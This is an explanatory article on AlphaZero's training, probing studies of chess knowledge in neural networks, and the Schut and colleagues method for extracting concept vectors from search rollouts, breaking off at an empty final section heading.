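# Discovering concepts unknown to humans in AlphaZero and teaching them to chess grandmasters

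## AlphaZero and earlier attempts to read its chess knowledge

AlphaZero is a DeepMind program that taught itself chess and plays it better than any human. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) searched its neural network for ideas that human chess lacks. They turned the ideas they found into puzzles and showed these, with AlphaZero's solutions, to four grandmasters who hold or have held world championship titles. All four then picked AlphaZero's move more often on new puzzles of the same kinds. Together they picked it 24 times in 51, compared with 13 times in 52 at the start.

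The significance of that result depends a good deal on how AlphaZero works and on how much of its chess knowledge researchers had already interpreted.

### How AlphaZero learns and chooses a move

Until 2017, the strongest chess programs scored positions using features that human experts had chosen, such as the worth of each piece or the safety of the king, and searched through millions of continuations. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) introduced AlphaZero, which used none of these features. It started with only the rules of the game and a neural network whose parameters were random. AlphaZero also mastered Go and shogi (Japanese chess) with the same method, but each game needs its own network. *Learning to Play* (2026), a survey of reinforcement learning in games, notes that a network trained on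 chess cannot play Go well.

For any position, the network outputs a policy and a value. The policy assigns a probability to each legal move. The value is a number between −1 (a loss) and +1 (a win) that estimates how the game will end for the player to move.

AlphaZero chooses its move by running a Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS) rather than simply playing the move with the highest probability. The search builds a tree of possible continuations from the current position. Each simulation starts at the root and follows one move at a time, favouring moves that the policy rates highly and that have led to good values in earlier simulations, with a bonus for moves that few simulations have tried. When the simulation reaches a position at the edge of the tree, the network's evaluation of that position goes into the running average of every move on the path. After enough simulations, one move has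 most of the visits, and in a match AlphaZero plays it. If the policy gives a queen sacrifice a probability of two percent, but the few simulations that try it return good values, the search will try it more often, and AlphaZero may end up playing it.

A rollout is one path through this tree, including its moves and the positions they lead to. Schut and colleagues later compared AlphaZero's preferred rollout with clearly worse ones to find concepts.

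AlphaZero searches selectively, examining about 60 thousand positions a second, compared with about 60 million for Stockfish, the leading conventional program of the time (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2018, *AlphaZero*). AlphaZero nevertheless won 155 games of a 1,000-game match against Stockfish and lost six.

During training AlphaZero plays both sides of every game and runs 800 simulations before each move. For each position it stores the share of visits that the search gave to each move, written π, and the final result z, which is −1, 0 or +1. The training procedure then adjusts the network's parameters θ to reduce the loss

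l = (z − v)² − π · log p + c‖θ‖²

where v is the value and p the policy. Suppose the network gave a position a value of 0.2 and the player to move went on to win. The first term is then (1 − 0.2)² = 0.64, and the adjustment pushes the value of that position upwards. The second term is smallest when the policy matches the distribution of visits, and the third keeps the parameters from growing large. The second term does most to explain how a program can improve with no teacher. Search normally finds better moves than the raw policy does, so the policy always has a target somewhat better than itself, and a better policy makes the next search better too.

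Silver and colleagues ran 700,000 such steps in their 2017 experiments, each on a batch of 4,096 positions, and generated 44 million games along the way. The training took nine hours on several thousand of Google's specialised chips, and the program had overtaken Stockfish after four. The training used no human games, so anything in the network that resembles human chess developed independently.

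### Layers, activations and checkpoints

The network receives the board as a stack of 119 grids of 8×8 squares. Fourteen grids describe each of eight positions, the current one and the seven before it. Twelve of the fourteen show the two sides' six kinds of piece, and two record repetitions. The remaining seven grids encode information such as castling rights and whose move it is.

The data then pass through 19 residual blocks. Each block computes a correction with two convolutions, adds it to the block's input and sets negative results to zero. A convolution combines the numbers at one square only with those at the neighbouring squares, so the network needs several blocks to work out how far a bishop can travel along a diagonal. Because each block adds to its input rather than replacing it, a plain fact such as a pawn's location can pass through the whole stack more or less intact. After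 the last block the network splits into two branches, or heads, one for each output. *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2023), the preprint of the study, numbers the parts as follows.

| Layer | Part of the network | Numbers produced for one position |
|---|---|---|
| Input | Board, recent positions, rules information | 7,616 |
| 1–19 | Residual blocks | 16,384 at each |
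| 20–22 | Value head | 64, then 256, then the value itself |
| 23–24 | Policy head | 16,384, then one entry for each of 4,672 conceivable moves |

A layer's activations are the numbers it produces for a position. Layer 19 produces 256 for each of the 64 squares, or 16,384 in total (8×8×256). If we treat these numbers as coordinates, every chess position has its own point in a 16,384-dimensional space. The concept vectors of the 2025 study are directions in such spaces.

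A checkpoint is a copy of the network saved at some point in training. Early checkpoints have learned less chess, so they help show when a piece of knowledge appeared. The later study also uses them as the networks to be taught.

The difference in strength between two checkpoints is usually given in Elo points, the rating scale of competitive chess. If one player is rated d points above another, the formula predicts an average score of 1/(1 + 10^(−d/400)) per game, where a win counts 1 and a draw ½. It also works backwards. When McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2021), in *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero*, played two checkpoints against each other from sharp openings, the one with 64,000 training steps won 82.3% of the games against the one with 32,000 and drew 13.6%. That is a score of 0.89 per game, or a gap of 365 points. Doubling the training again, to 128,000 steps, gained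 only 152. The gap that matters most in the grandmaster study is one of 75 points, for which the formula gives an expected score of about 0.61. (The preprint has 0.68, which would correspond to roughly 130 points.)

### Probing for human concepts

A linear probe is a simple test of whether a layer carries a piece of information, such as whether the player to move still has both bishops (the bishop pair). Suppose the layer has three activations. The researcher labels a set of positions yes or no and fits one weight to each activation so that the weighted sum is positive for the yes positions and negative for the others. If the fitted weights are 2, 0 and −1, a position with activations 3, 7 and 1 scores 6 + 0 − 1 = 5, a yes. A position with activations 1, 4 and 6 scores −4, a no. The researcher then checks whether the same weights also correctly sort positions not used in the fitting.

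These probes are deliberately simple. A more powerful model might compute the answer itself from where the pieces are, whereas a weighted sum can use only information that the layer already represents in nearly finished form. Researchers often add a penalty that drives most of the weights to exactly zero, like the middle one here. This sparsity makes chance fits less likely when there are 16,384 activations to choose from.

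McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022), in *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, applied the test to AlphaZero on a large scale. They defined each concept as a function that computes a number or a yes-or-no answer from a position. Some concepts came from Stockfish 8's scoring code, which has components including material, king safety, mobility and threats. They wrote another 116 themselves, including pins, forks and contested files. The positions came from 100,000 games in ChessBase, an archive of human play. For each concept, they fitted a separate probe at every layer and at many checkpoints of a training run of one million steps, then scored it on positions not used to fit it. They also fitted probes to the raw board and to an untrained network, so that they could attribute any improvement over these baselines to what the network had learned. They studied the network without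 the search.

The probes found many human concepts in the network. For many of these concepts, the probes did poorly until about 32,000 steps, roughly 3% of the way through training, and then improved quickly. At the same stage, concepts such as king safety and mobility became useful for predicting the network's value output, while material had become useful earlier. The relative piece values inferred from that output settled near those in beginners' books after 128,000 steps. The policy also shifted to the standard human opening moves between 25,000 and 60,000 steps.

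Vladimir Kramnik, a former world champion and a co-author, looked at games between checkpoints before seeing any of these measurements. He judged that the version at 16,000 steps evaluated material only crudely, that the version at 32,000 evaluated it soundly, and that later versions differed mainly in how well they assessed attacks on the king. His assessment fits the order that the probes and the value output suggest. Because he made it blind, it is decent evidence that the probes track real features of the play.

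Some of AlphaZero's preferences, however, are specific to a single training run. In one of the main lines of the Ruy Lopez opening, human experts consider two replies for Black about equally good. Of four networks that differed only in their random starting point, two gave one reply a probability of around 90%, and the other two gave the other reply more than 85%. A strong preference in one network is therefore weak evidence about chess itself, which matters when a single AlphaZero network is used for teaching.

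The reconstruction of human concepts was also incomplete. For numerical concepts, McGrath and colleagues used r², which is 1 when the probe predicts the concept perfectly and 0 when it does no better than guessing the average. For Stockfish's overall evaluation of a position, r² passed 0.75 about halfway up the trained network, which is surprisingly high for a weighted sum but still leaves as much as a quarter of the variation unexplained. Some concepts, many of them about pawns, had a low r² throughout the network. Others, including threats and the balance of material, were easy to read in the earlier layers but harder to read in the later ones, presumably because the network had used the information and discarded it, or had recoded it in a form that no weighted sum can recover.

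A shortfall of this kind is hard to interpret. The knowledge may be missing, or it may be spread over so many activations that the sparsity penalty hides it. This could happen with the threat to capture a queen, which looks different for every square the queen might stand on. Or AlphaZero may evaluate the concept differently from Stockfish's programmers. McGrath and colleagues found such a disagreement among the largest errors of the probe for Stockfish's evaluation. In all twelve extreme cases where the probe favoured White more than Stockfish did, White could capture Black's queen. Stockfish's scoring code can ignore a half-finished exchange because its search always plays exchanges out. AlphaZero's search may stop in the middle of one, so its network has to account for the capture.

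A high score shows only a correlation, so the network might be computing something that tends to accompany the concept rather than the concept itself.

### Looking without a list

A probe needs labels, which people have to supply. McGrath and colleagues could test for the bishop pair because they could write a function that detects one. Nobody can write such a function, or collect examples, for an idea that nobody has had. A longer list of concepts does not help, since someone must already know each concept to add it. The errors of existing probes can hint that something else is going on, as with the queen captures, but people then have to recognise what it is. The choice of positions is a further limit, because a sample of human games will contain few of the situations that arise only when AlphaZero plays itself.

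Most of the probes stopped improving about halfway up the network. McGrath and colleagues concluded that the later blocks were either selecting moves or computing features they had not probed for.

They tried one method that needs no labels, non-negative matrix factorisation, which approximates the 256 activations at each square as a mixture of fewer recurring patterns, or factors, with no negative amounts allowed. They extracted 36 factors from each of 20 layers (counting the convolution before the first residual block as a layer), 720 in total, and drew on a chessboard where each one was active. Some were easy to interpret. A pair of factors in the early layers showed the diagonal moves open to the player and to the opponent. In the first layer these reached at most three squares, as expected from convolutions that see only neighbouring squares. A factor in the third layer showed how many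 enemy pieces could move to each square. Another seemed to mark promising moves, including the capture of an undefended queen.

Most of the factors in the later layers remained unexplained. The method searched for factors without using labels, but a factor counted as understood only when a person looked at the picture and recognised a familiar idea. Factors for unfamiliar ideas and artefacts of the method would therefore both remain unexplained, with no way to tell them apart using this procedure.

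Chess players, meanwhile, had been studying AlphaZero through its games. The grandmaster Matthew Sadler and Natasha Regan, a Women's International Master, went through thousands of them for their book *Game Changer* (2019). According to them, AlphaZero swarms its pieces around the enemy king and plays to keep its own pieces mobile and the opponent's confined. They also describe it giving up material early for an advantage that shows only much later. Silver and colleagues reported these observations shortly before the book appeared. The preprint by Schut and colleagues mentions another habit analysed in the book, advancing the pawns at the edges of the board with moves such as a4 and h4.

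Players can use such descriptions immediately, whereas nobody could use a factor from a late layer. But attacking the king, restricting the opponent and sacrificing for the long term are all old ideas, and Sadler and Regan described an unusual emphasis among them. Schut and colleagues object that this approach still interprets the machine's knowledge through human knowledge, which limits what it can find. McGrath and colleagues had ended their paper by asking whether one could go beyond finding human knowledge in the network and learn something new. Five of them, McGrath, Tomašev, Hassabis, Kim and Paquet, joined Schut to write the study that tried to do this.

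## What it means for a network to know something humans do not

Schut and colleagues define two sets. M contains a machine's concepts and knowledge and the abilities these make possible, and H contains the same for humans. M∩H is what both know, such as the importance of king safety. H−M is what only humans know. It may include the skill of complicating a drawn position in the hope that a tired opponent makes a mistake, since AlphaZero trained only against itself. Schut and colleagues are looking for concepts in M−H, which is what only the machine knows.

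No single person has all of H. A grandmaster may miss an idea that other grandmasters know well, and an archive of games records only what people chose to play. Schut and colleagues picked chess partly because people have studied it for so long that the limits of H are fairly clear, at least compared with science or medicine.

### Move 37

Their example of M−H comes from Go. In March 2016 AlphaGo, an earlier DeepMind program, played a five-game match against Lee Sedol, who had won 18 world titles. Its 37th move in the second game put a stone on the fifth line from the edge. Halina (2021), in *Insightful artificial intelligence*, contrasts this move with a Go proverb that recommends the fourth line for influence and the third for territory. Lee took 15 minutes to reply, and AlphaGo won the game.

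After the match, Google put the chance of a human playing the move at 1 in 10,000. It gave the same odds for Lee's move 78 in the fourth game. Since a human did play that move, rarity alone cannot place a move in M−H.

How AlphaGo came to choose the move is better evidence. Unlike AlphaZero, AlphaGo first learned from human games, so its policy gave very low probabilities to moves that humans hardly ever play. Bailey (2017) reasons in *Was AlphaGo's Move 37 Inevitable?* that the move must have had a very high value to overcome its low probability, and that AlphaGo must have learned that value by playing itself. Bailey adds that another training run might never have explored such moves.

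Even so, one move cannot show whether AlphaGo had a general idea or had simply calculated that this stone worked in this position. Some of its habits are better evidence of general ideas, because they recur from game to game and other players can copy them. Halina reports that AlphaGo regularly breaks off a joseki (a standard local sequence that players consider balanced) one or more moves early to play elsewhere. It also crawls along the second line, which another proverb describes as the route to defeat.

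### Computation, reasoning and knowledge

A machine may play better than humans because it computes more, because it reasons in new ways with ideas humans already have, or because it has knowledge that humans lack. Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat Garry Kasparov in 1997, is the usual example of the first case. Its chess knowledge came from people, and it searched about 200 million positions a second.

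Schut and colleagues set computation aside and count the other two as superhuman knowledge. This definition is broad enough to include better judgement about familiar ideas. A strong player may know better than a weaker one when to give up a pawn for active pieces, even if both know the same ideas. If AlphaZero judges such sacrifices better than any human, its judgement belongs to M−H, even though chess books have discussed the idea for a century. Finding superhuman knowledge in this sense is easier and less surprising than finding a wholly new idea would be.

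Endgame tablebases are a harder case. Ken Thompson built one for queen against rook in the early 1980s, according to ChessBase's *Perfect endgame play*. He generated all 1.9 million legal positions and worked backwards from the checkmates. He first found the positions where the stronger side could mate at once, then those where the defender could not avoid reaching one of them, and continued until every winning position had a distance to mate. A program that looks up its moves in the table plays this ending perfectly, and many grandmasters, given the queen, could not beat it.

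If M includes every ability a machine has, the tablebase belongs in M−H, since no human can match it. But knowing the best move in one position need not help with the next, so the only sure way to pass on the whole ability is to hand over the whole table. It makes more sense to count the table as computation that Thompson did in advance and stored. Someone who studied it might find a rule that gave the right move in thousands of positions they had never seen. That rule would be new knowledge, but the person would have discovered it, not the machine.

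AlphaZero falls somewhere between Deep Blue and a person with such a rule. Its policy must learn to imitate the search, including in new positions, so training condenses a great deal of computation into the network's parameters. Some of what the parameters encode may be widely applicable ideas, and the rest may be many small corrections that have no description shorter than the parameters.

Researchers can at least measure how much of a program's skill depends on searching during the game. *On the Road to Perfection?* (Haque, Wei and Müller, 2021) compares the moves of Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program similar to AlphaZero, with tablebases in three- and four-piece endings. It counts errors separately for the policy alone and for the full search. When the policy alone finds a correct move, the network must have stored something that helps, though this could be a small correction rather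 than an idea.

Schut and colleagues point out that computation can also lead to knowledge. They accept that nobody can transfer AlphaZero's computing capacity to a human, but an idea that AlphaZero found using it may still be teachable.

### Concepts and plans

Schut and colleagues define a concept as a "unit of knowledge". Knowledge is information that helps solve a task, and a unit of it contains nothing irrelevant. They test whether information is knowledge by passing it to another person or program and seeing whether the recipient can use it. They deliberately do not require that humans already understand the concept or have a name for it.

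In the paper's example, someone who has learned what a beak is can find the beaks on birds they have never seen. In the preprint's version, the learner uses the concept to identify birds instead. Identifying birds shows that the concept is useful for something else, whereas finding beaks shows only that the learner has the concept. The grandmaster experiment is closer to finding beaks. The players saw new positions selected with the same concept vectors and scored when they chose AlphaZero's move, so their results cannot show whether they became better at chess in general.

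The method looks for sparse vectors to make concepts minimal. Sparsity is only a rough substitute for minimality, since a vector with few non-zero entries can still mix two ideas, and a simple idea may need many entries.

Schut and colleagues look for concepts that explain plans. A plan is a series of moves that a player chooses because they serve one or more concepts. Every plan in chess has the same final aim, the best possible result, so that aim cannot explain why AlphaZero attacks the king in one position and regroups its pieces in another. The explanation has to come from intermediate goals, such as winning a particular piece or controlling more of the board. The researchers assume that plans in similar positions share such goals, and that the shared goal corresponds to a concept. They can therefore do without human labels, because if AlphaZero prefers certain lines for the same reason,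 that reason should leave a common trace in its activations.

The definition of a plan already includes a concept, so it is not evidence that AlphaZero's play is based on concepts. AlphaZero might prefer a line because each alternative fails to a different tactic, and these tactics may have nothing in common. Schut and colleagues acknowledge that a plan may also combine several concepts, but they look for a single concept behind each plan.

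### Four premises and their weak points

The argument of the study needs four claims:

1. AlphaZero's strength rests partly on concepts.
2. Some of these concepts are linear directions in its activations.
3. Some of these directions represent ideas that are absent from human chess.
4. Human experts can learn those ideas.

A skeptic could attribute AlphaZero's strength to search and a vast number of corrections that each apply to a few positions, rather than to concepts. Schut and colleagues respond with the teachability test, in which they train an earlier checkpoint, the student, on examples of one concept and then test it on new examples. They compare the student's policy with the teacher's without letting the student search, so any gain must come from something general in the examples. The test doesn't show whether AlphaZero's own strength depends on the concept. A more direct test would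 change the activations along the concept's direction and check whether the moves change accordingly, but the preprint reports this only for human concepts.

The claim about linear directions is a strong assumption, as Schut and colleagues say. Some familiar ideas can't be expressed as a weighted sum of simpler facts. Suppose each side has one bishop. Let a be 1 if White's bishop is on light squares and 0 if it is on dark ones, and let b be the same for Black's. The bishops are of opposite colours when exactly one of the two numbers is 1, which often makes an endgame hard to win. To identify opposite colours, a weighted sum w₁a + w₂b would have to be above some threshold t when exactly one of the numbers is 1, so w₁ and w₂ would both be greater than t. It would also have to be below t when both numbers are 0, so t would be positive. But then w₁ + w₂ would be greater than 2t, and so greater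 than t, which means the sum would also be above the threshold when both bishops are on light squares.

A network can get round this by computing the answer in a later block and storing it as a separate activation, so that it can be recovered with a weighted sum. A concept may therefore be linear in one layer but not in another. Schut and colleagues acknowledge that the assumption has limitations, and cite Chen, Bei and Rudin (2020) among its critics, but note that linear probes have found many complex concepts in different kinds of networks. The method will miss any concepts that are not linear, but this does not make the ones it finds less valid. A vector that combines several unrelated ideas would be a more serious problem. As a check, they find vectors for human concepts, for which the right answers are available, and test them on positions not used to find them.

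Showing that an idea is absent from human chess is harder, because the evidence consists of games, which leave out many ideas that players know but rejected in analysis or never had a chance to use. Schut and colleagues compare the network's activations on AlphaZero's games with those on grandmasters' games. They first compare the rank of the two sets of activations, which counts independent directions, and then give each concept a novelty score. Both measures can show that something is rare or missing in the human sample, but people may still know it.

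For the last claim, they turned to world-class grandmasters. They refer to the psychologist Lev Vygotsky's zone of proximal development, which covers what a learner can do with help but not yet alone. Grandmasters at this level are the people most likely to have AlphaZero's ideas within that zone. The obvious objection to the experiment is that they may have learned to expect strange moves rather than learned the particular concepts.

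The claims about novelty and learning are also in tension, because an idea that a grandmaster can learn from a few puzzles was probably close to something they already knew, while an idea far outside human chess might be impossible to teach this way. The study is therefore most likely to find concepts in M−H that lie close to H.

### When human concepts are hard to find

The absence of human concepts from a layer does not show that the network has something else there. Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues came close to drawing that conclusion in *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess* (2025). They studied a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, that has 270 million parameters and plays at grandmaster level without search. The network reads a position and a candidate move as a row of 79 tokens, or symbols, and each of its 18 layers produces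 1,024 activations for every token.

They took six concepts from the Strategic Test Suite, a collection of 1,500 positions that experts had sorted by theme. The concepts were knight outposts, open files and diagonals, centre control, pawn play in the centre, and pawn advances on each wing. They used three probes to try to separate positions with a concept from positions without it at layers 2, 5, 10 and 15. One was a sparse concept vector adapted from Schut and colleagues, and another was logistic regression, a standard linear classifier. Both read only the activations of the move token. The third, a small neural network, read the activations of all the tokens.

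The probes were up to 85% accurate in the early layers. By layer 15, their accuracy had typically fallen to between 50% and 65%, compared with 50% for guessing. Lomasov and colleagues describe the deeper layers as "alien" and see a conflict between playing well and representing chess as humans do.

They also tested the probes on Chess960, a variant that shuffles the back-rank pieces at the start, so memorised openings are of little use. Experts rated above 2200 labelled 240 positions from strong Chess960 games, 40 for each concept. The sparse vectors, fitted on standard chess, had the following accuracies.

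| Concept | Standard chess | Chess960 |
|---|---|---|
| Pawn advances, a- to c-files | 83.3% | 76.5% |
| Pawn advances, f- to h-files | 84.6% | 75.8% |
| Centre control | 77.2% | 72.9% |
| Knight outposts | 83.6% | 72.4% |
| Open files and diagonals | 78.3% | 71.3% |
| Pawn play in the centre | 85.7% | 74.6% |

Across all three probes, the drop ranges from about 1.5 to 12 percentage points, although Lomasov and colleagues give it as 10–20% in the paper's text. They conclude that the network relies on memorised patterns rather than abstract understanding. But the sparse vectors stayed above 70% on a kind of position they had not been fitted to, so much of their performance carried over. Part of the drop may also come from the new positions and their labels, which different experts supplied.

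The fall in the deeper layers has several possible causes that involve no new concepts. The network may have moved the information to tokens that two of the probes never read. The third probe did read them, but it scored only 57–67% on standard chess, well below the others. It could have matched the logistic regression by ignoring every token except the move, so its low scores suggest that it was poorly fitted. The network may also have discarded the information or encoded it differently, as AlphaZero seems to do with threats. An untrained network, which contains no chess concepts, could also score close to 50%.

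The high scores in the early layers are equally ambiguous. McGrath and colleagues found that activations in AlphaZero's first layer respond to local arrangements, such as three pieces side by side on d3, e3 and f3 with the squares in front of them empty. Knight outposts and pawn advances depend heavily on arrangements like these, so a probe may score well in these layers only because the board is still easy to read there. Unlike McGrath and colleagues, Lomasov and colleagues report no baseline from the raw board or an untrained network.

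Results from other chess networks also make it hard to equate depth with a departure from human thinking. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) studied another transformer, whose preferences for most of Stockfish's concepts fluctuated erratically in the early layers and followed steadier trends in later ones. *Increasing Skill Level Recruits Deeper Attention Layers in a Frozen Chess Transformer* (2026) found that Maia-3, which learned to imitate human players, draws on deeper layers when it imitates stronger players.

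AlphaZero shows no comparable loss. In their preprint, Schut and colleagues found vectors for concepts from the same Strategic Test Suite and tested them on positions they had held back. The vectors ranked the positions correctly in 92% of comparisons at layer 19, the last residual block, and in 90% at layer 23, in the policy head. They then searched for new concepts in these two layers.

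## Extracting concept vectors from AlphaZero's search

Schut and colleagues look for new concepts in the choices AlphaZero makes during search. If the network's activations encode why AlphaZero prefers one line, some weighted sum of those activations should be higher along that line than along the rejected ones. The weights in that sum form the concept vector. Nobody has to label the positions, because the search ranks the lines.

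### Choosing positions and rollouts

The positions came from 1,308 games that AlphaZero played against itself. Once trained, AlphaZero always plays a given position the same way on the same hardware, so Schut and colleagues started the games from different positions in the Encyclopaedia of Chess Openings, a standard catalogue. They then compared the final network with a checkpoint from step 512,000, which was 75 Elo points weaker, and kept the 3,974 positions where the two policies' most probable moves differed.

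This filter favours ideas that AlphaZero learned late, when it already played very well. It doesn't guarantee that the final network chooses the better move, because two networks can choose different moves of equal strength, as the four networks did for Black's reply in the Ruy Lopez.

AlphaZero then searched each position. The chosen rollout is the line in which both sides play the search's highest-rated moves. Schut and colleagues followed it to a depth T of 5 or 10, counting each side's moves separately. A subpar rollout is another path in the same tree whose value was at least 0.20 lower "and/or" whose visit count was lower by at least 10% of the most visited move's count.

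The value threshold is much stricter than the visit threshold. Values run from −1 to +1, so a gap of 0.20 means a tenth of a point per game in expected score, which is a clear difference between good and bad play at this level. For the visit threshold, if the preferred move has 500 visits, an alternative with 450 qualifies, and it may be almost as good. For the labelled puzzles described below, Schut and colleagues required both gaps and took the most visited line that met them. For AlphaZero's own games, the "and/or" wording makes it unclear how many of the rejected lines were really worse.

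### Turning preferences into inequalities

Schut and colleagues distinguish three possible reasons for preferring one rollout to another. In active planning, the chosen rollout has more of some concept, such as active pieces. In prophylactic planning, the chosen rollout avoids something that would happen in the other, such as the loss of a piece. In the random case, the rollouts are about equally good and the choice is arbitrary. The required gaps in value and visits are meant to remove the random cases.

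For active planning, they solve this problem:

minimise ‖v‖₁ subject to v·z⁺ₜ ≥ v·z⁻ₜ for every depth t ≤ T

Here z⁺ₜ stands for the activations of one layer at depth t of the chosen rollout, and z⁻ₜ for the activations at the same depth of the subpar rollout. The product v·z is the weighted sum of the activations, so each inequality requires the concept to be at least as strong in the chosen rollout as in the subpar one after the same number of moves. ‖v‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of the vector's entries, and minimising it pushes most entries to exactly zero. The problem is convex, so a solver cannot get stuck on a solution that is only locally the best. Each concept vector has its own optimisation problem.

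A static concept is present in a single position, while a dynamic concept appears only over a sequence of positions. Schut and colleagues give the example of a car being on the highway (static) or accelerating (dynamic). They look for new concepts only among dynamic ones, and use static concepts to test the method. For a static concept, the inequalities compare positions that have it with positions that don't.

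The 2025 paper also mentions a simpler static condition, v·z ≥ 0 for every position known to contain the concept. This condition alone does little to identify a concept, because a residual block never outputs negative numbers, so any vector without negative entries satisfies it for every concept. The comparison with positions that lack the concept is mainly what makes the vector specific to it.

Concept activation vectors, a popular tool in image recognition, also rely on positive and negative examples. *A survey on Concept-Based Approaches for Model Improvement* (Gupta and Narayanan, 2024) describes how the researcher trains a linear classifier to separate the activations of the two groups and takes the direction perpendicular to the boundary. The negative examples are often random images, and the result depends on which ones the researcher picks. A subpar rollout matches its positive example,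 the chosen rollout, much more closely because both start from the same position. Whatever the two lines have in common, such as an unchanged pawn structure, largely cancels out when the method compares them.

For prophylactic planning, the inequalities are reversed. If v satisfies the reversed inequalities, −v satisfies the original ones and has the same norm, so a vector for "avoids an exposed king" is the negative of a vector for "exposes the king". The optimisation therefore does not distinguish active plans from prophylactic ones, and whoever interprets the vector has to decide which description fits.

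The inequalities are also stricter than the description of active planning suggests, because they require an advantage at every depth, not just at the end. For example, a player may retreat a knight to bring it to a better square three moves later. A simple measure of piece activity falls before it rises along that line, so its vector would violate an early inequality. The method can still find a vector for this plan, but only one that responds to the plan from the start.

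### One player or both

AlphaZero's network represents the board from the perspective of the player to move, so the perspective switches with each move in a rollout. Suppose a weighted sum measures how active that player's pieces are. In a line that starts with White to move, it measures White's activity at depths 2 and 4 and Black's at depths 1 and 3. If White plans to become more active while restricting Black, the sum should be higher at even depths and lower at odd depths than in the subpar line.

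Schut and colleagues therefore use two versions. The "single" version compares every second position, for concepts that matter to one player. The "both" version compares every position, for concepts that mean the same thing whoever is to move, such as how open the position is. In tests on known openings, the "single" version and the "both" version at depths 5 and 10 all satisfied at least 99% of held-out comparisons, so these tests don't show that either version is better.

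### Branching at several depths

One rejected line gives few inequalities. To obtain more, Schut and colleagues also take subpar rollouts that leave the chosen line later on. After AlphaZero's preferred first move, for instance, the search will have examined several replies, and a poor reply starts another line for comparison. The full problem is

minimise ‖v‖₁ subject to v·z⁺ₜ ≥ v·z⁻ₜ,ⱼ for every t ≤ T and j ≤ T̃

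where j is the depth at which the subpar line branches off. The latest branching point, T̃, is T − 5, so that every alternative continues for at least five moves. With T = 5, alternatives can branch off only at the starting position. With T = 10, they can do so at any depth from 0 to 5.

Comparing the chosen line with several rejected lines is meant to rule out more vectors that fit by accident and make it less likely that a vector mixes unrelated ideas. For example, a vector that fits only because one rejected line loses a rook will probably fail on another that loses no material.

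The number of inequalities is still modest. For a chosen rollout of depth 10 with one alternative at each branching point, the line that branches off at the start gives ten comparisons, the next gives nine, and so on down to five, for a total of 45. A rollout of depth 5 gives only five, and the single version keeps just two of them.

### A worked example

Suppose a layer has three activations instead of 16,384. At one depth, the chosen rollout has activations (3, 1, 2) and the subpar one (1, 1, 1), a difference of (2, 0, 1). At another depth they have (2, 1.5, 4) and (1, 1, 4), a difference of (1, 0.5, 0). Suppose also that the weighted sum must be higher in the chosen rollout by a margin of at least 1. The vector v = (v₁, v₂, v₃) then has to satisfy

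2v₁ + v₃ ≥ 1 and v₁ + 0.5v₂ ≥ 1

The solution is (1, 0, 0), which gives 2 for the first difference and 1 for the second, and has a norm of 1. Any other vector that satisfies both inequalities has a larger norm. The second inequality requires v₁ + v₂/2 to be at least 1, so weight on the second activation contributes half as much as the same weight on the first, and weight on the third contributes nothing.

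The answer depends on the choice of norm. If the solver minimised the sum of the squared entries instead, the answer would be (0.8, 0.4, 0), because spreading the weight over two entries gives a smaller sum of squares than putting it all on one. With thousands of activations, a vector found this way would usually have thousands of small non-zero entries.

Without the margin, the solution to the example would be (0, 0, 0). This vector makes both sides of every inequality equal, which "≥" allows, and no vector has a smaller norm. For the same reason, the zero vector would solve every problem of this form. The formulas in the 2025 paper and the preprint include neither a margin nor any other condition that excludes zero. The only implementation detail in the preprint's appendix is the use of a standard solver from the software package CVXPY.

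The constraint needs a margin, whose size is unimportant because doubling it doubles the vector and leaves the direction unchanged. The strict inequality that Lomasov and colleagues use in describing their version of the method would not be enough. It excludes the zero vector, but any vector that satisfies it can be scaled down towards zero and still satisfy it, so the problem has no smallest solution.

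Schut and colleagues must have used some constraint that rules out a zero vector, which would satisfy all the held-out comparisons or, if ties counted as failures, none of them. Most of their imperfect scores fall in between. The choice of constraint could affect the results, since requiring a margin for each comparison, for example, can give a different direction from requiring a fixed total for all of them. The paper doesn't specify the constraint, so someone trying to reproduce the vectors would have to guess it.

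### How little a few comparisons settle

In the worked example, the vectors (1, 0, 0) and (0, 2, 2) put weight on different activations but give the same results, 2 for the first difference and 1 for the second. The method picks (1, 0, 0) only because its norm is smaller. On a new pair of positions with a difference of (1, −1, −1), the two vectors give results with opposite signs, +1 for (1, 0, 0) and −4 for (0, 2, 2).

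At layer 19, there are only 45 comparisons for 16,384 activations, so one can add at least 16,339 independent directions to a concept vector without changing the result of any comparison. The method selects among the possible vectors by preferring a small norm, which is a reasonable way to represent the concept but isn't evidence from AlphaZero's play. This preference also depends on the scale of the activations. An activation that varies ten times as much as another needs only a tenth of the weight to satisfy the same inequality, so the method will tend to select it even if the other tracks the idea just as well. The preprint mentions no rescaling to correct for this.

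Using only a few comparisons also makes the vector sparse automatically. Any solvable problem of this type with a margin has a solution with no more non-zero entries than inequalities. Five comparisons can therefore produce a vector with at most five non-zero entries, even when the reason for AlphaZero's choice is complicated. With a single comparison, all the weight goes to whichever activation differs most between the two positions. Sparsity is therefore weak evidence that the vector has isolated a simple idea.

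The solver's success in finding a vector also means little. If the differences are linearly independent, as 45 differences in a space of 16,384 dimensions easily can be, any set of preferences has a vector that satisfies it. If we reverse the second preference in the example, so that the weighted sum has to be lower in the chosen rollout, the vector (0, −2, 1) works. Tossing a coin to decide which line counts as "chosen" would also produce concept vectors that perfectly fit the data used to find them.

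The layout of layer 19 also limits how well a concept vector generalizes. The vector has a separate entry for every activation on every square, so a vector with few non-zero entries depends on only a few activations on particular squares. If it responds to a strong knight on e5, nothing in the method makes it respond to an equally strong knight on d5. Earlier blocks may have spread the relevant information across the board, which would reduce the problem. If they haven't, the vector will describe a feature of one position rather than an idea that applies to many.

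Schut and colleagues expect this. They write that many of the vectors may represent known concepts or apply to only one position, and they rely on later filters to remove these. It is less clear how many positions contribute to each vector. The formula for new concepts compares lines from a single starting position, and the preprint describes no step for grouping similar positions from AlphaZero's games. But the 2025 paper says that each vector comes from games in which AlphaZero carried out similar plans. If a vector had to fit many such games, its direction would be much better determined.

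### Tests on human concepts

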